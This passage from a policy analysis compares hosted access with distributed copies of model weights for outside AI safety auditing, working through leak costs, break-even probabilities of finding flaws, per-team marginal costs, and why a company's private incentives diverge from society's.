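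The answer depends on that assumption. If a leak from the hosted system exposed the weights and cost $10 billion, the $70 million gain would become a $20 million loss. If a leaked copy did only $1 billion of harm, the copied model would also produce a $70 million gain. The difference in running costs is too small to matter. A host's first task is therefore to ensure that a stolen login never gives access to the weights. The same reasoning suggests giving researchers copies of old models that open models have overtaken, since a leak of those would do little harm.

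Hosted access breaks even if the chance of finding a flaw is 0.6 per cent, and copies break even at 4.2 per cent. Nobody knows the real chance, because most auditing experiments used planted flaws. A sceptic who puts it at 0.1 per cent should reject both schemes unless the harm avoided is much larger than $5 billion.

Lawmakers can apply the same test to each additional team. If the leak risk and running costs rise in proportion to the number of teams, a twenty-first hosted team adds $0.5 million in expected leaks and $1 million in running costs. To justify that, it has to raise the chance of finding a serious flaw by 0.03 percentage points. A twenty-first team with its own copy has to raise it by 0.21 points. Hosting can therefore support many more teams before adding another is no longer worth the risk.

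The calculation counts everyone's gains and losses, but a company would count only its own. Suppose the company would have suffered a tenth of the harm the research prevents, but would bear all the leak and running costs. Its expected benefit is then $10 million and its cost $30 million, so it would refuse a hosted scheme worth $70 million to society. Reimbursing the running costs would not change its mind, because the leak risk alone would cancel the benefit.
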